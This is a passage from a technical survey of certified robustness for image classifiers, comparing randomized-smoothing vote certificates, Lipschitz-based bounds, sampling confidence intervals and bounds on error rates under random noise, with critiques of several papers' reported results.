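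The table probably also overstates the effect of the new bound. If the two noisy certificates differed only in their slope bound, every image certified at 0.25 by the combined bound would have a noise-only radius of at least $0.25 \times 0.79$, or about 0.198. The percentage of images certified by the combined bound at 0.25 therefore could not exceed the percentage certified by noise alone at 0.19. The paper reports 39.09% for the combined bound and 31.99% for noise alone, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

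The noise-only row also uses a weak form of smoothing, because it divides a margin by the greatest slope instead of using the usual vote certificate, whose radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. At $\sigma = 0.34$, votes from 10,000 copies can certify a radius of up to 1.08, and a radius of 0.5 needs a proven vote share of 93%. Delattre and colleagues do not report the vote radius for the 5-Lipschitz network, so their test does not show whether the combined bound beats an ordinary vote. For comparison, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reached 58% at radius 0.5 with votes in 2019, though its network had no Lipschitz constraints and its training was designed for smoothing.

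Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, show how much the choice between the two formulas can matter. They classify an image by how well a diffusion model removes noise from it when conditioned on each class in turn. Their first certificate, which uses a bound on the greatest slope, cannot exceed a radius of 0.39 and averaged 0.156. They then adapted the classifier to noisy images and used the vote radius, which gave certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75.

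### A case where the vote wins

A variant of the toy case shows why votes can do better. Let the margin be $x$ clipped between −0.2 and 0.2, so that it has slope 1 near the boundary and is constant further out. The test point is still $x = 1$, at distance 1 from the boundary. The erf bound applies to any function with a limited range, so we can apply it to this margin directly, with $b = 0.4$ and $L = 1$.

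At $\sigma = 0.5$ the averaged margin is 0.190. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant alone gives a radius of 0.19. The probability that the noise lies within 0.2 of 0 is 0.311, so the combined bound gives a radius of $0.190/0.311 = 0.61$. Clipping changes no votes, so the vote radius is still 0.99 with 100,000 samples.

The combined radius is too small for the same reason as the greatest-slope radius for votes. The slope of the averaged margin is 0.047 at the test point and reaches 0.311 only at the boundary.

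Here are the radii at other noise levels, with exact averages for the margins and 100,000 samples for the votes:

| $\sigma$ | Lipschitz constant alone | Noise slope alone | Combined | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The combined bound certifies a larger radius than the vote only below a noise level of about 0.052, where it is no better than the Lipschitz constant alone. It improves most on the two simple bounds at a noise level of 0.16, close to $\sigma^*$, but the vote's radius there is more than twice as large. The pattern extends beyond this example, since with two classes and noise $\sigma^*$, even the largest possible margin certifies a radius of only $1.6\sigma^*$, while 100,000 unanimous votes certify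 $3.8\sigma^*$.

A loose Lipschitz bound moves the crossover closer to zero. If the designer can prove only $L = 10$ for the clipped margin, ten times its true value, the vote gives the larger radius at noise levels above about 0.005. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius from $L$ alone falls from 0.19 to 0.019, but the combined radius falls only from 0.61 to 0.59, because at that noise level it hardly depends on $L$. The combined bound is therefore safe to use with a loose $L$, but it is then barely better than the bound from the noise slope alone.

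The Lipschitz bounds available for ordinary networks are far looser still, so a designer who can use larger noise should rely on the vote for those networks. The Lipschitz bound is more useful when it is tight and the noise has to stay small.

### Adding a Lipschitz constraint to the worst case

The proof of the vote radius can also use the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. The proof bounds the rate of change of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by $1/\sigma$, which depends only on the noise, so knowing $L$ might allow a smaller bound.

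*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre et al., 2025) combines the network's Lipschitz bound with the noise. Let $F$ be the probability that the network assigns to the right class, and $p$ its average over the noise. The half-space proof needs only a function between 0 and 1, so the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ also holds for this averaged score. A hard vote has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps between 0 and 1, but $F$ can have one, $L$, because it can change gradually. The resulting certificate applies to the averaged-score classifier, although it builds on the formula for votes.

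Their worst-case problem asks for the steepest possible average at $x$:

$$\max_F\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top\varepsilon\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le F \le 1,\quad \mathbb{E}[F(x+\varepsilon)] = p,\quad F \text{ is } L\text{-Lipschitz}.$$

Averaging $F$ over all directions perpendicular to $u$ preserves the three conditions and leaves a one-dimensional problem. The paper solves it with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from control theory, by treating the slope of $F$ as a control bounded between $-L$ and $L$. Without the Lipschitz condition, the worst $F$ is a step from 0 to 1, which is the half-space again. With the condition, the worst $F$ is a ramp that rises at rate $L$ from 0 at some point $s_0$ to 1 at $s_0 + 1/L$. The step is the 0-1 loss turned upside down, and the ramp is the ramp loss turned upside down.

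The average $p$ fixes the ramp's position. Writing $\Phi_\sigma$ for the distribution function of the noise along $u$, the condition and the resulting slope are

$$p = 1 - L\int_{s_0}^{s_0+1/L}\Phi_\sigma(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{slope} = L\big[\Phi_\sigma(s_0 + 1/L) - \Phi_\sigma(s_0)\big].$$

The slope is again $L$ times the share of the noise that falls on the ramp. At $p = 1/2$ the ramp is centred and the formula gives the erf bound with $b = 1$. The slope is lower at other values of $p$ because the ramp is off-centre.

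Dividing this slope by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, gives the rate of change of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If $\lambda$ is the greatest such rate in a ball around the input, the new radius is $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\lambda$, provided this is no larger than the ball's radius. Without the Lipschitz condition, $\lambda$ is $1/\sigma$. Adding a condition can only lower the maximum, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/\sigma$ and the new radius is at least as large as before. The paper proves this for the radius that compares the right class's probability with 1/2, but its experiments use a two-class version.

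A designer can add information other than a Lipschitz constraint to the worst-case problem. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* adds the network's responses to several noise distributions, but finding the worst case then requires fitting several constants in a difficult stochastic optimisation. The Lipschitz version has only one unknown, $s_0$, which a standard root-finder computes to machine precision.

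For illustration, the paper uses $L = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.12$. With an averaged score of $p = 0.9$ for the right class, the bounds in this section give these radii, with $\lambda$ computed at the input itself:

| Bound | $\sigma = 0.12$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise slope alone | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| Combined slope (erf) | 0.142 | 0.100 |
| $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | 0.154 | 0.013 |
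| $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\lambda$ | 0.177 | 0.057 |

At $\sigma = 0.12$ the constraint enlarges the radius by 15%. The gain is 18% at $p = 0.6$ and 11% at $p = 0.99$, which fits the paper's observation that the constraint matters less for confident predictions. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the new radius is more than four times the old one and no longer shrinks to zero with the noise. It is still smaller than the radius from the Lipschitz constant alone, because the formula applies the rate of change of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ at 0.9 along the whole path, and that rate is lower nearer to 1/2. If $L = 4$ is a proven bound, all five radii hold for the same averaged-score classifier, so a designer can compute them all and keep the largest.

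### How much the constraint gained in practice

The measured gains are harder to judge, because the paper reports them only as curves. Delattre and colleagues trained the Lipschitz-constrained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.12$. Over 1,000 images, the accuracy curve for the new radius lies above the standard certified accuracy and closer to the accuracy under attack. They conclude that ignoring the network's smoothness explains part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The true gap may be smaller than the figure suggests, because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, and a stronger attack would lower the accuracy under attack.

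The paper acknowledges that the new curve is an approximation and guarantees nothing. The curve relies on a Lipschitz constant found by search instead of a proven bound, and it evaluates the rate $\lambda$ only at the image itself. For the same network, the product of the layers' constants is 6. Using 6 instead of 4 in the worked example cuts the gain at $p = 0.9$ from 15% to about 7%. Even the 6 is not strictly proven, because the paper computes the layers' norms by power iteration, which approaches them from below. In an ordinary network, the product is so large that the constraint has no noticeable effect.

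Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, show that a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be too small to support a formal guarantee. Their detector rejects inputs with suspiciously small margins, and its proof requires a large enough constant for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every tested attack within the permitted size, but the estimated constant was large enough for the guarantee in only 62–82% of cases.

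### Confidence intervals with many classes

The other half of the 2025 paper concerns sampling and applies to ordinary votes on any network. The general vote formula needs a lower bound on the winner's share $p$ and an upper bound on the runner-up's share $p_B$. Because the true runner-up isn't known in advance, the cautious solution is to compute an interval for every class and divide the failure probability $\alpha$ equally among them (the Bonferroni correction). On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, each interval is then allowed a failure probability of one in a million, which makes the intervals wide.

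Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of intervals by grouping classes. Their algorithm uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to identify the leading class and the runner-up, then puts all the other classes into one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the algorithm removes the class with the most votes from the group and checks again. It then uses a fresh batch to compute a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for each remaining class or group. An upper bound on a group's total share also holds for every class in it. The method usually ends with three to five intervals instead of 1,000, without extra network runs.

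On 500 ImageNet images, the grouped intervals did about as well as the better of two standard methods. The simple formula with $p_B = 1 - p$ works best with little noise, when one class gets most of the votes. Separate intervals for all classes work better once heavy noise spreads the votes out.

The paper also criticises earlier work for splitting $\alpha$ between two intervals, and gives a counterexample in which such intervals fall short of their intended confidence level. The criticism is right if the same samples also select the leading class. But if a separate batch selects it, as in the paper's own algorithm, splitting $\alpha$ in two is enough. One can compute an upper bound for every other class, each with failure probability $\alpha/2$, and use the largest. The largest bound can be too low only if the bound for the true runner-up is too low, which has probability at most $\alpha/2$.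 The other $\alpha/2$ covers the leader's lower bound.

The practical difference is small. Suppose the leader has 45% of 10,000 votes, five classes have 10% each, and the last 5% are scattered. The exact shares would certify $0.58\sigma$. Intervals for all 1,000 classes certify $0.51\sigma$, the grouping method's seven intervals certify $0.52\sigma$, and the two-part split certifies $0.53\sigma$.

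## Estimating each loss from samples

A certificate for a noisy system must subtract an allowance for sampling error, which depends on how much the recorded vote or score varies between noisy copies. Votes and scores vary by very different amounts, so the choice of loss affects how many copies a certificate needs.

### How much votes and scores vary

A vote that is right with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when $p = 1/2$, however small the noise. In the toy case, an input on the boundary gets half of its votes right whether $\sigma$ is 0.5 or 0.0001.

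A Lipschitz score varies less as the noise falls. Delattre and colleagues (2023) apply the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a score $h$ with Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x+\varepsilon)] \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla h(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2L^2.$$

Comparing the scores of two independent noisy copies gives only the bound $d\,\sigma^2L^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The inequality removes the factor $d$, which is very large for images. In the toy case, the variance of the margin is exactly $\sigma^2$, or 0.0001 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

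Delattre and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variable that stays close to its mean of 1/2. If it is uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, its variance is about 0.000033. Replacing it with 1 when it is above 1/2 and with 0 otherwise raises the variance to 1/4, the largest possible for a variable between 0 and 1.

This comparison makes votes look worse than they are, because the vote radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Near an even split, an error in $p$ causes an error about $2.5\sigma$ times as large in the radius, so a smaller $\sigma$ also reduces the error in the radius. For a designer who wants to certify 90% of the true distance in the toy case, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and a known slope for the margin, votes need only about 9% more copies than margins very close to the boundary. At a distance of $\sigma$, the designer needs about 2,200 votes or 1,400 margins. At $3\sigma$,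 the designer needs about 6,000 votes or 154 margins, and at $5\sigma$, about 2 million votes or 56 margins. Votes are therefore least efficient far from the boundary, where nearly all of them are the same, even though their variance there is tiny.

### Intervals for votes and for bounded scores

The margin counts above rely on a proven slope. Without one, a designer needs an interval that uses only the range of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says to subtract

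$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

from the observed average. It holds for every distribution on that range, so it gives no credit for scores that barely vary. The empirical Bernstein inequality does, because it uses the sample variance $S$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The second term accounts for the chance that a sample misses rare low scores and so understates the variance. It remains even when every observed score is the same. Liang prints the inequality with $\ln(1/\alpha)$ in both places, which makes the allowance slightly too small.

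For votes, the Clopper-Pearson interval adapts to the variance automatically. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024), its width shrinks from $\sqrt{p(1-p)\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$ for divided votes to $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$ for nearly unanimous ones. The two Bernstein terms scale the same way, with larger constants.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the allowances are:

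| Observed sample | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, half of them right | 0.0155 | 0.0186 | 0.0213 |
| Votes, all of them right | 0.0007 | 0.0186 | 0.0018 |
| Scores with standard deviation 0.1 | – | 0.0186 | 0.0057 |
| Scores with standard deviation 0.01 | – | 0.0186 | 0.0022 |

Evenly divided votes would need about 74,000 copies to reduce the allowance to 0.0057. But scores lose this advantage when the votes are unanimous. Reducing the scores' standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the Bernstein allowance only from 0.0057 to 0.0022, and it cannot fall below 0.0018. In the vote radius formula, an observed average of 1 certifies $2.92\sigma$ with the Bernstein interval and $2.08\sigma$ with Hoeffding's, compared with $3.20\sigma$ with Clopper-Pearson.

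### From raw scores to class weights

A network's raw scores have no fixed range, so the designer first maps them to non-negative class weights that sum to 1. The hard maximum gives all the weight to the top class, which turns the average into a vote. Softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. Sparsemax returns the weights nearest to the raw scores in Euclidean distance, and often gives weak classes exactly 0. Dividing the scores by a temperature $t$ before softmax or sparsemax moves the weights toward the hard maximum when $t$ is small and toward equal weights when $t$ is large.

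For raw scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, the weights are:

| Map | $t = 1$ | $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maximum | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| Softmax | 0.51, 0.34, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 |

Suppose noise changes the scores to 0.9, 1.1 and 0. The first class's weight then falls from 1 to 0 under the hard maximum. At $t = 1$, it falls from 0.70 to 0.40 under sparsemax and from 0.51 to 0.38 under softmax. The maps that give the top class a larger margin also vary more under noise, which Delattre and colleagues call the trade-off between margin and variance.

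The map also changes the average itself, which can matter more than the variance. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a weight of 0.95 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest. The vote share is 0.6, but the average weight is 0.75. The vote radius formula is valid for any weight between 0 and 1, so the exact radii are $0.25\sigma$ for the vote and $0.67\sigma$ for the average weight. Estimating from 10,000 copies reduces both by a similar amount, to $0.21\sigma$ and $0.64\sigma$, so nearly all of the average weight's advantage comes from the network being more confident when it is right. If the network were right on most copies but gave the right label a weight only just above 0.5 on them, the vote would have the larger radius.

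### Choosing a map for each image

The best map depends on the image, so Delattre and colleagues select one for each image. Their procedure first runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies and stores the raw scores. It then tries the hard maximum, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures from 0.01 to 50, subtracts the Bernstein allowance, and keeps the combination with the largest radius. This search needs no further network runs because it remaps the stored scores, which takes almost no computation. The procedure then computes the certificate from a fresh, larger batch so that the selection does not bias it.

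They compared this with a 2023 system by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise with a diffusion model, classifies the result with a vision transformer and takes a vote. Both methods used the same networks. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 copies, taking the best of three noise levels at each radius:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
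| Vote | 86.72% | 74.41% | 58.25% | 40.96% | 29.91% |
| Selected map | 88.49% | 76.21% | 60.22% | 43.76% | 32.35% |

The time per image rose from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, the largest gain was at radius 1, from 51.55% to 53.85%, and there was no gain at radius 1.5.

The gains are much larger at high noise. With $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 33.08% to 43.19%. But a designer targeting radius 0.5 would not use that much noise, since the plain vote already reaches 58.25% at $\sigma = 0.25$.

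The guarantee is also weaker than an ordinary smoothing certificate, because it covers only the smoothed classifier with the map selected at $x$. If an attacker changes the input, the deployed system selects again and may pick a different map, whose prediction the certificate does not cover. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids this by certifying that its choice of noise level is stable. Using one map for all images would also avoid it, but would lose some of the gain.

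Two statistical details make the reported numbers less certain. The algorithm as printed gives every class the full failure probability $\alpha$. Dividing $\alpha$ among the classes, as Delattre and colleagues (2025) recommend, would increase the variance term by 14% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. The paper also reports 14.31% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 3, but the Bernstein interval cannot certify a radius above 2.92 with $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 copies. The experiments must therefore have used another interval for those images, probably Clopper-Pearson.

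### How much of the gain comes from the runner-up

The selection procedure uses the general radius formula, with a separate upper bound on the runner-up's weight, whereas the usual vote certificate uses the simpler formula with $1 - p$. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 2023 baseline also used a separate bound. If it didn't, part of the improvement comes from the bound rather than the maps.

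That part could be large at high noise. Delattre and colleagues computed both radii with the Bernstein interval on a set of ImageNet images. The separate bound made no difference at $\sigma = 0.25$. It raised the radius by 26% at $\sigma = 0.4$ and more than doubled it at $\sigma = 0.5$, and at $\sigma = 0.6$ the simpler formula certified nothing. (The published radii seem to lack a factor of $\sigma/2$, since 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 5.89 at $\sigma = 0.25$, but this does not affect the ratios.) Voráček made a similar comparison with votes alone. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, bounding the runner-up separately raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61, and how he split $\alpha$ between the two bounds made little difference.

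The ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from the maps and how much from the runner-up bound. One part compares Hoeffding's interval with Bernstein's on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the other compares maps and temperatures on a single ImageNet image at $\sigma = 1$. In the second part, softmax and sparsemax beat the hard maximum at well-chosen temperatures, but the hard maximum is also given the Bernstein interval, although Clopper-Pearson would be tighter for votes. A fair test would use the same network to compare the selected map with a hard-maximum vote that has Clopper-Pearson intervals and its own runner-up bound. Without that test, the runner-up bound most plausibly explains much of the gain at high noise. The gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.2 is more likely to come from the maps.

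### Using the whole distribution of scores

An average discards most of the information in the samples. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a class whose score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. The half-space argument uses only the average, so its certificate must also hold for a network that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. It therefore certifies a radius of only $0.13\sigma$. But if the score is 0.55 with probability 1, no perturbation can change the average.

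Their method sets thresholds $0 = s_0 < s_1 < \dots < s_k$ and finds a lower bound $p_j$ on the share of copies with a score of at least $s_j$. "The score is at least $s_j$" is either true or false of each copy, so the half-space argument applies to every threshold separately. Adding up the slices gives a bound on the averaged score $\bar s$ after a perturbation:

$$\bar s(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}(s_j - s_{j-1})\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

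The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality bounds all the shares at once. Its allowance is the same $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ as Hoeffding's, so covering many thresholds does not increase it. In the example, 100,000 copies certify that the average stays above 1/2 up to a radius of $1.18\sigma$. This is about ten times the radius from the average alone, but the radius still shrinks in proportion to the noise. Finite samples cannot rule out rare low scores, and without a bound on the slope, these could fill the region just beyond the noise.

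Kumar and colleagues aimed to certify confidence as well as the label. With $\sigma = 0.25$, they found that an image's certified radius was very weakly related to its softmax score. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. On both data sets, using the distribution of scores gave clearly better certificates than using the average score. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* also reports slightly higher certified accuracy from requiring a positive average margin than from using the average score. Only the margin shows when a class leads all the others with less than half of the total weight.

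In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) keep the vote but let the network abstain on a noisy copy when it is uncertain, for example when the margin is small. Each outcome is still a yes-or-no event, so the intervals used for votes still apply. One of their radii guarantees that the system keeps its label and stays confident. The other guarantees only that the system never confidently switches to a different label. On CIFAR-10, this second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius without abstention.

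### Fewer network runs per input

Often we only need to know whether an input is robust at one given radius. Most inputs can be decided with far fewer than 100,000 copies, so a fixed sample of that size is wasteful. But checking an ordinary interval after every copy gives it many chances to miss the true value of $p$. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain $p$ at the same time with probability $1 - \alpha$. In one version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of $p$, at odds that would be fair if that value were true. The method rules out a value once the gambler's money has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 531 copies to decide robustness at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2, compared with 1,976 and 4,623 for the adaptive scheme from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*.

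Voráček also shortens the Clopper-Pearson interval by drawing a random number $W$ between 0 and 1. When all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound becomes $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and a typical $W$ of 1/2, this raises the largest radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.84\sigma$. If $W$ is below $\alpha$, which happens once in a thousand draws, the bound reaches 1 and the certified radius is infinite. That certificate is useless, although the failure rate over many draws is still at most $\alpha$.

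Liang's method of recording one margin per copy helps most with small samples. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 copies, and it rose from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500. Liang reports larger gains from averaging $\Phi^{-1}$ of each copy's weight, but the proof of the vote radius requires $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average weight. For weights of 0.99 and 0.60 in equal shares, the average of $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.29, while $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average is 0.82, so those gains may come from overstated radii.

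*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) saves the most computation by training a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. It measures how far these predictions exceed sampled lower bounds on a separate calibration set, then chooses an offset large enough to cover nearly all of the excesses. For a new input, the system runs the second network once, subtracts the offset from the top predicted share and applies the vote radius formula. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of the sampled version, which needs up to 10,000 runs per input. The computation saved makes up for the computation used in training after about 100,000 inputs.

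The guarantee holds on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker's input doesn't come from that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, whereas a sampled certificate is valid for any input. The certified ball also applies to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system outputs the second network's label, which a perturbation inside the ball may still change.

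## Certifying the error rate under random noise

When noise comes from a sensor or a careless typist, nobody picks the worst perturbation. The useful guarantee is then a limit on how often the noise produces a wrong label, not a certified radius. For Gaussian noise at an input $x$, the error rate is

$$q(x) = \Pr\big(m(x+\varepsilon) \le 0\big),$$

which is the average 0-1 loss over the noise. The system runs the network once on each noisy input and takes no vote. In the toy case the error rate is $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, or 2.3% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ at $\sigma = 0.1$.

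### What error-free samples prove

Suppose a designer runs the network on $n$ noisy copies and finds no errors. The lower bound on the vote share from unanimous votes, $\alpha^{1/n}$, then also limits the error rate:

$$q \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 7 in 100,000. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for drug trials in which no patient has a side effect.

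The noise level does not appear in this bound. In the toy case at $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is about $10^{19}$ times the true error rate, and reducing the noise further does not change the bound. Proving an error rate below one in a billion would take 6.9 billion error-free copies.

### An exponential bound from the margin

A known slope supplies the missing information. Suppose the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance ($K = \sqrt2\,L$ will do) and has a positive average $\mu$ under the noise. Write the noise as $\varepsilon = \sigma g$, where $g$ has independent standard normal coordinates. As a function of $g$, the margin has Lipschitz constant $K\sigma$. An error requires it to fall at least $\mu$ below its average, and the Gaussian concentration inequality that bounded the sampling error of the average margin also bounds the probability of such a fall:

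$$q(x) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the toy case $\mu = K = 1$, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound is $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. This is 25 times the true rate, but far lower than any bound we could prove from 100,000 error-free copies.

The designer has to estimate $\mu$ from samples and subtract the allowance for sampling error, $K\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, typical samples give these upper bounds on the error rate:

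| $\sigma$ | True rate | Counting errors | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 0.2 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.1 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-22}$ |

Counting errors works better when they are common enough to appear in the sample. The margin bound is better below a noise level of about 0.23, where it also needs very few samples. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the margin bound certifies an error rate below $10^{-20}$ from 100 noisy copies with an average margin of 1, while counting certifies only a rate below 6.7% from 100 correct labels.

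The median margin $M$ gives a sharper bound through the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This inequality implies that, among all sets with a given probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when every point within a fixed distance is added to it. The noisy inputs with a margin of at least $M$ have probability at least 1/2, and every input less than $M/K$ away from one of them still has a positive margin. The correctly labelled inputs are therefore at least as probable as a half-space of probability 1/2 extended by $M/K$, so

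$$q(x) \le \Phi\!\left(-\frac{M}{K\sigma}\right).$$

In the toy case this equals the true error rate at every noise level.

A loose $K$ weakens both bounds. If the designer can prove only $K = 10$ in the toy case, ten times the true slope, the exponential bound at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 61%, and it beats counting only below a noise level of about 0.023.

Researchers also use the exponential bound in theoretical work. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) study a model that divides its inputs into regions and fits a linear model in each, and they use the bound to limit the chance that noise moves an input into another region. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) starts from a trained network's margin at a noise-free point, so the proof must also bound how far the noise shifts the average margin. It bounds the error rate outside an excluded region by $\exp(-C(\log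 d)^c)$ in $d$ dimensions, for positive constants $C$ and $c$.

### The largest noise level for a target error rate

An engineer choosing a camera may start from a tolerable error rate $q^*$ and ask how noisy the camera can be. Solving the exponential bound for $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma \le \frac{\mu}{K\sqrt{2\ln(1/q^*)}}.$$

In general $\mu$ depends on $\sigma$, so the engineer has to estimate it at the noise level under consideration. In the toy case it is always 1, and the largest noise levels are:

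| Target error rate | True limit | Margin bound | Counting, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.21 | 0.19 | none |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.17 | 0.16 | none |

Making the target a million times stricter reduces the permitted noise by less than half, because the permitted noise depends on the target only through the square root of a logarithm.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the same formula for linear classifiers, with the distance to the boundary in place of $\mu/K$. Their version also covers correlated noise, where $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. A sensor with most of its noise in that direction therefore causes far more errors than one would expect from its average noise level. They also prove an upper limit on the tolerable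 noise, but it is loose for small error rates. For a target error rate of $10^{-3}$ at distance 1, the formula gives a limit of 0.27, while the upper limit is 1.03.

### Why random noise has to be so large

The dimension $d$ does not appear in the bounds on the error rate, although Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. Near a flat boundary, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ regardless of $d$. A worst-case perturbation, by contrast, lies entirely along that perpendicular direction.

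For example, if a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is at distance 0.5 from a flat boundary, a worst-case perturbation of length 0.5 reaches the boundary. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.052$ has a typical length of 20, forty times as long, but crosses the boundary with a probability of less than 1 in $10^{21}$.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that a perturbation in a random direction must be on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. The result holds with high probability for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries have low enough curvature. On ImageNet the factor is about 400. Franceschi and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of noise, provided the boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

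This protection shrinks quickly if an adversary has some control, so a low error rate under random noise is poor evidence of robustness to attacks. Fawzi and colleagues also let the adversary choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, which reduces the factor to about $\sqrt{d/k}$. When $k$ is 1% of $d$, the adversary can change the label with a perturbation only about 10 times the worst-case length. In tests on four image classifiers, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation length was within 10% of this formula's prediction.

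### Sampling without a known slope

Most networks in use have no useful bound on $K$, so researchers have tried to certify error rates from samples alone. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, look for the largest number $r$ that does not exceed the margin on any of $n$ noisy copies. This is a linear program with one unknown, and its solution is simply the smallest sampled margin. If that margin is not negative, the error rate is at most $q$ with failure probability $\alpha$, provided

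$$n \ge \frac{2}{q}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha + 1\right).$$

The method records margins, but its bound on the error rate uses only their signs, so a smallest margin of 10 gives the same bound as one of 0.001. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the method proves an error rate below 16 in 100,000 in either case, which is 2.3 times the bound from counting error-free copies. The size of the smallest margin does give a separate guarantee that the margin falls below this value at most a fraction $q$ of the time.

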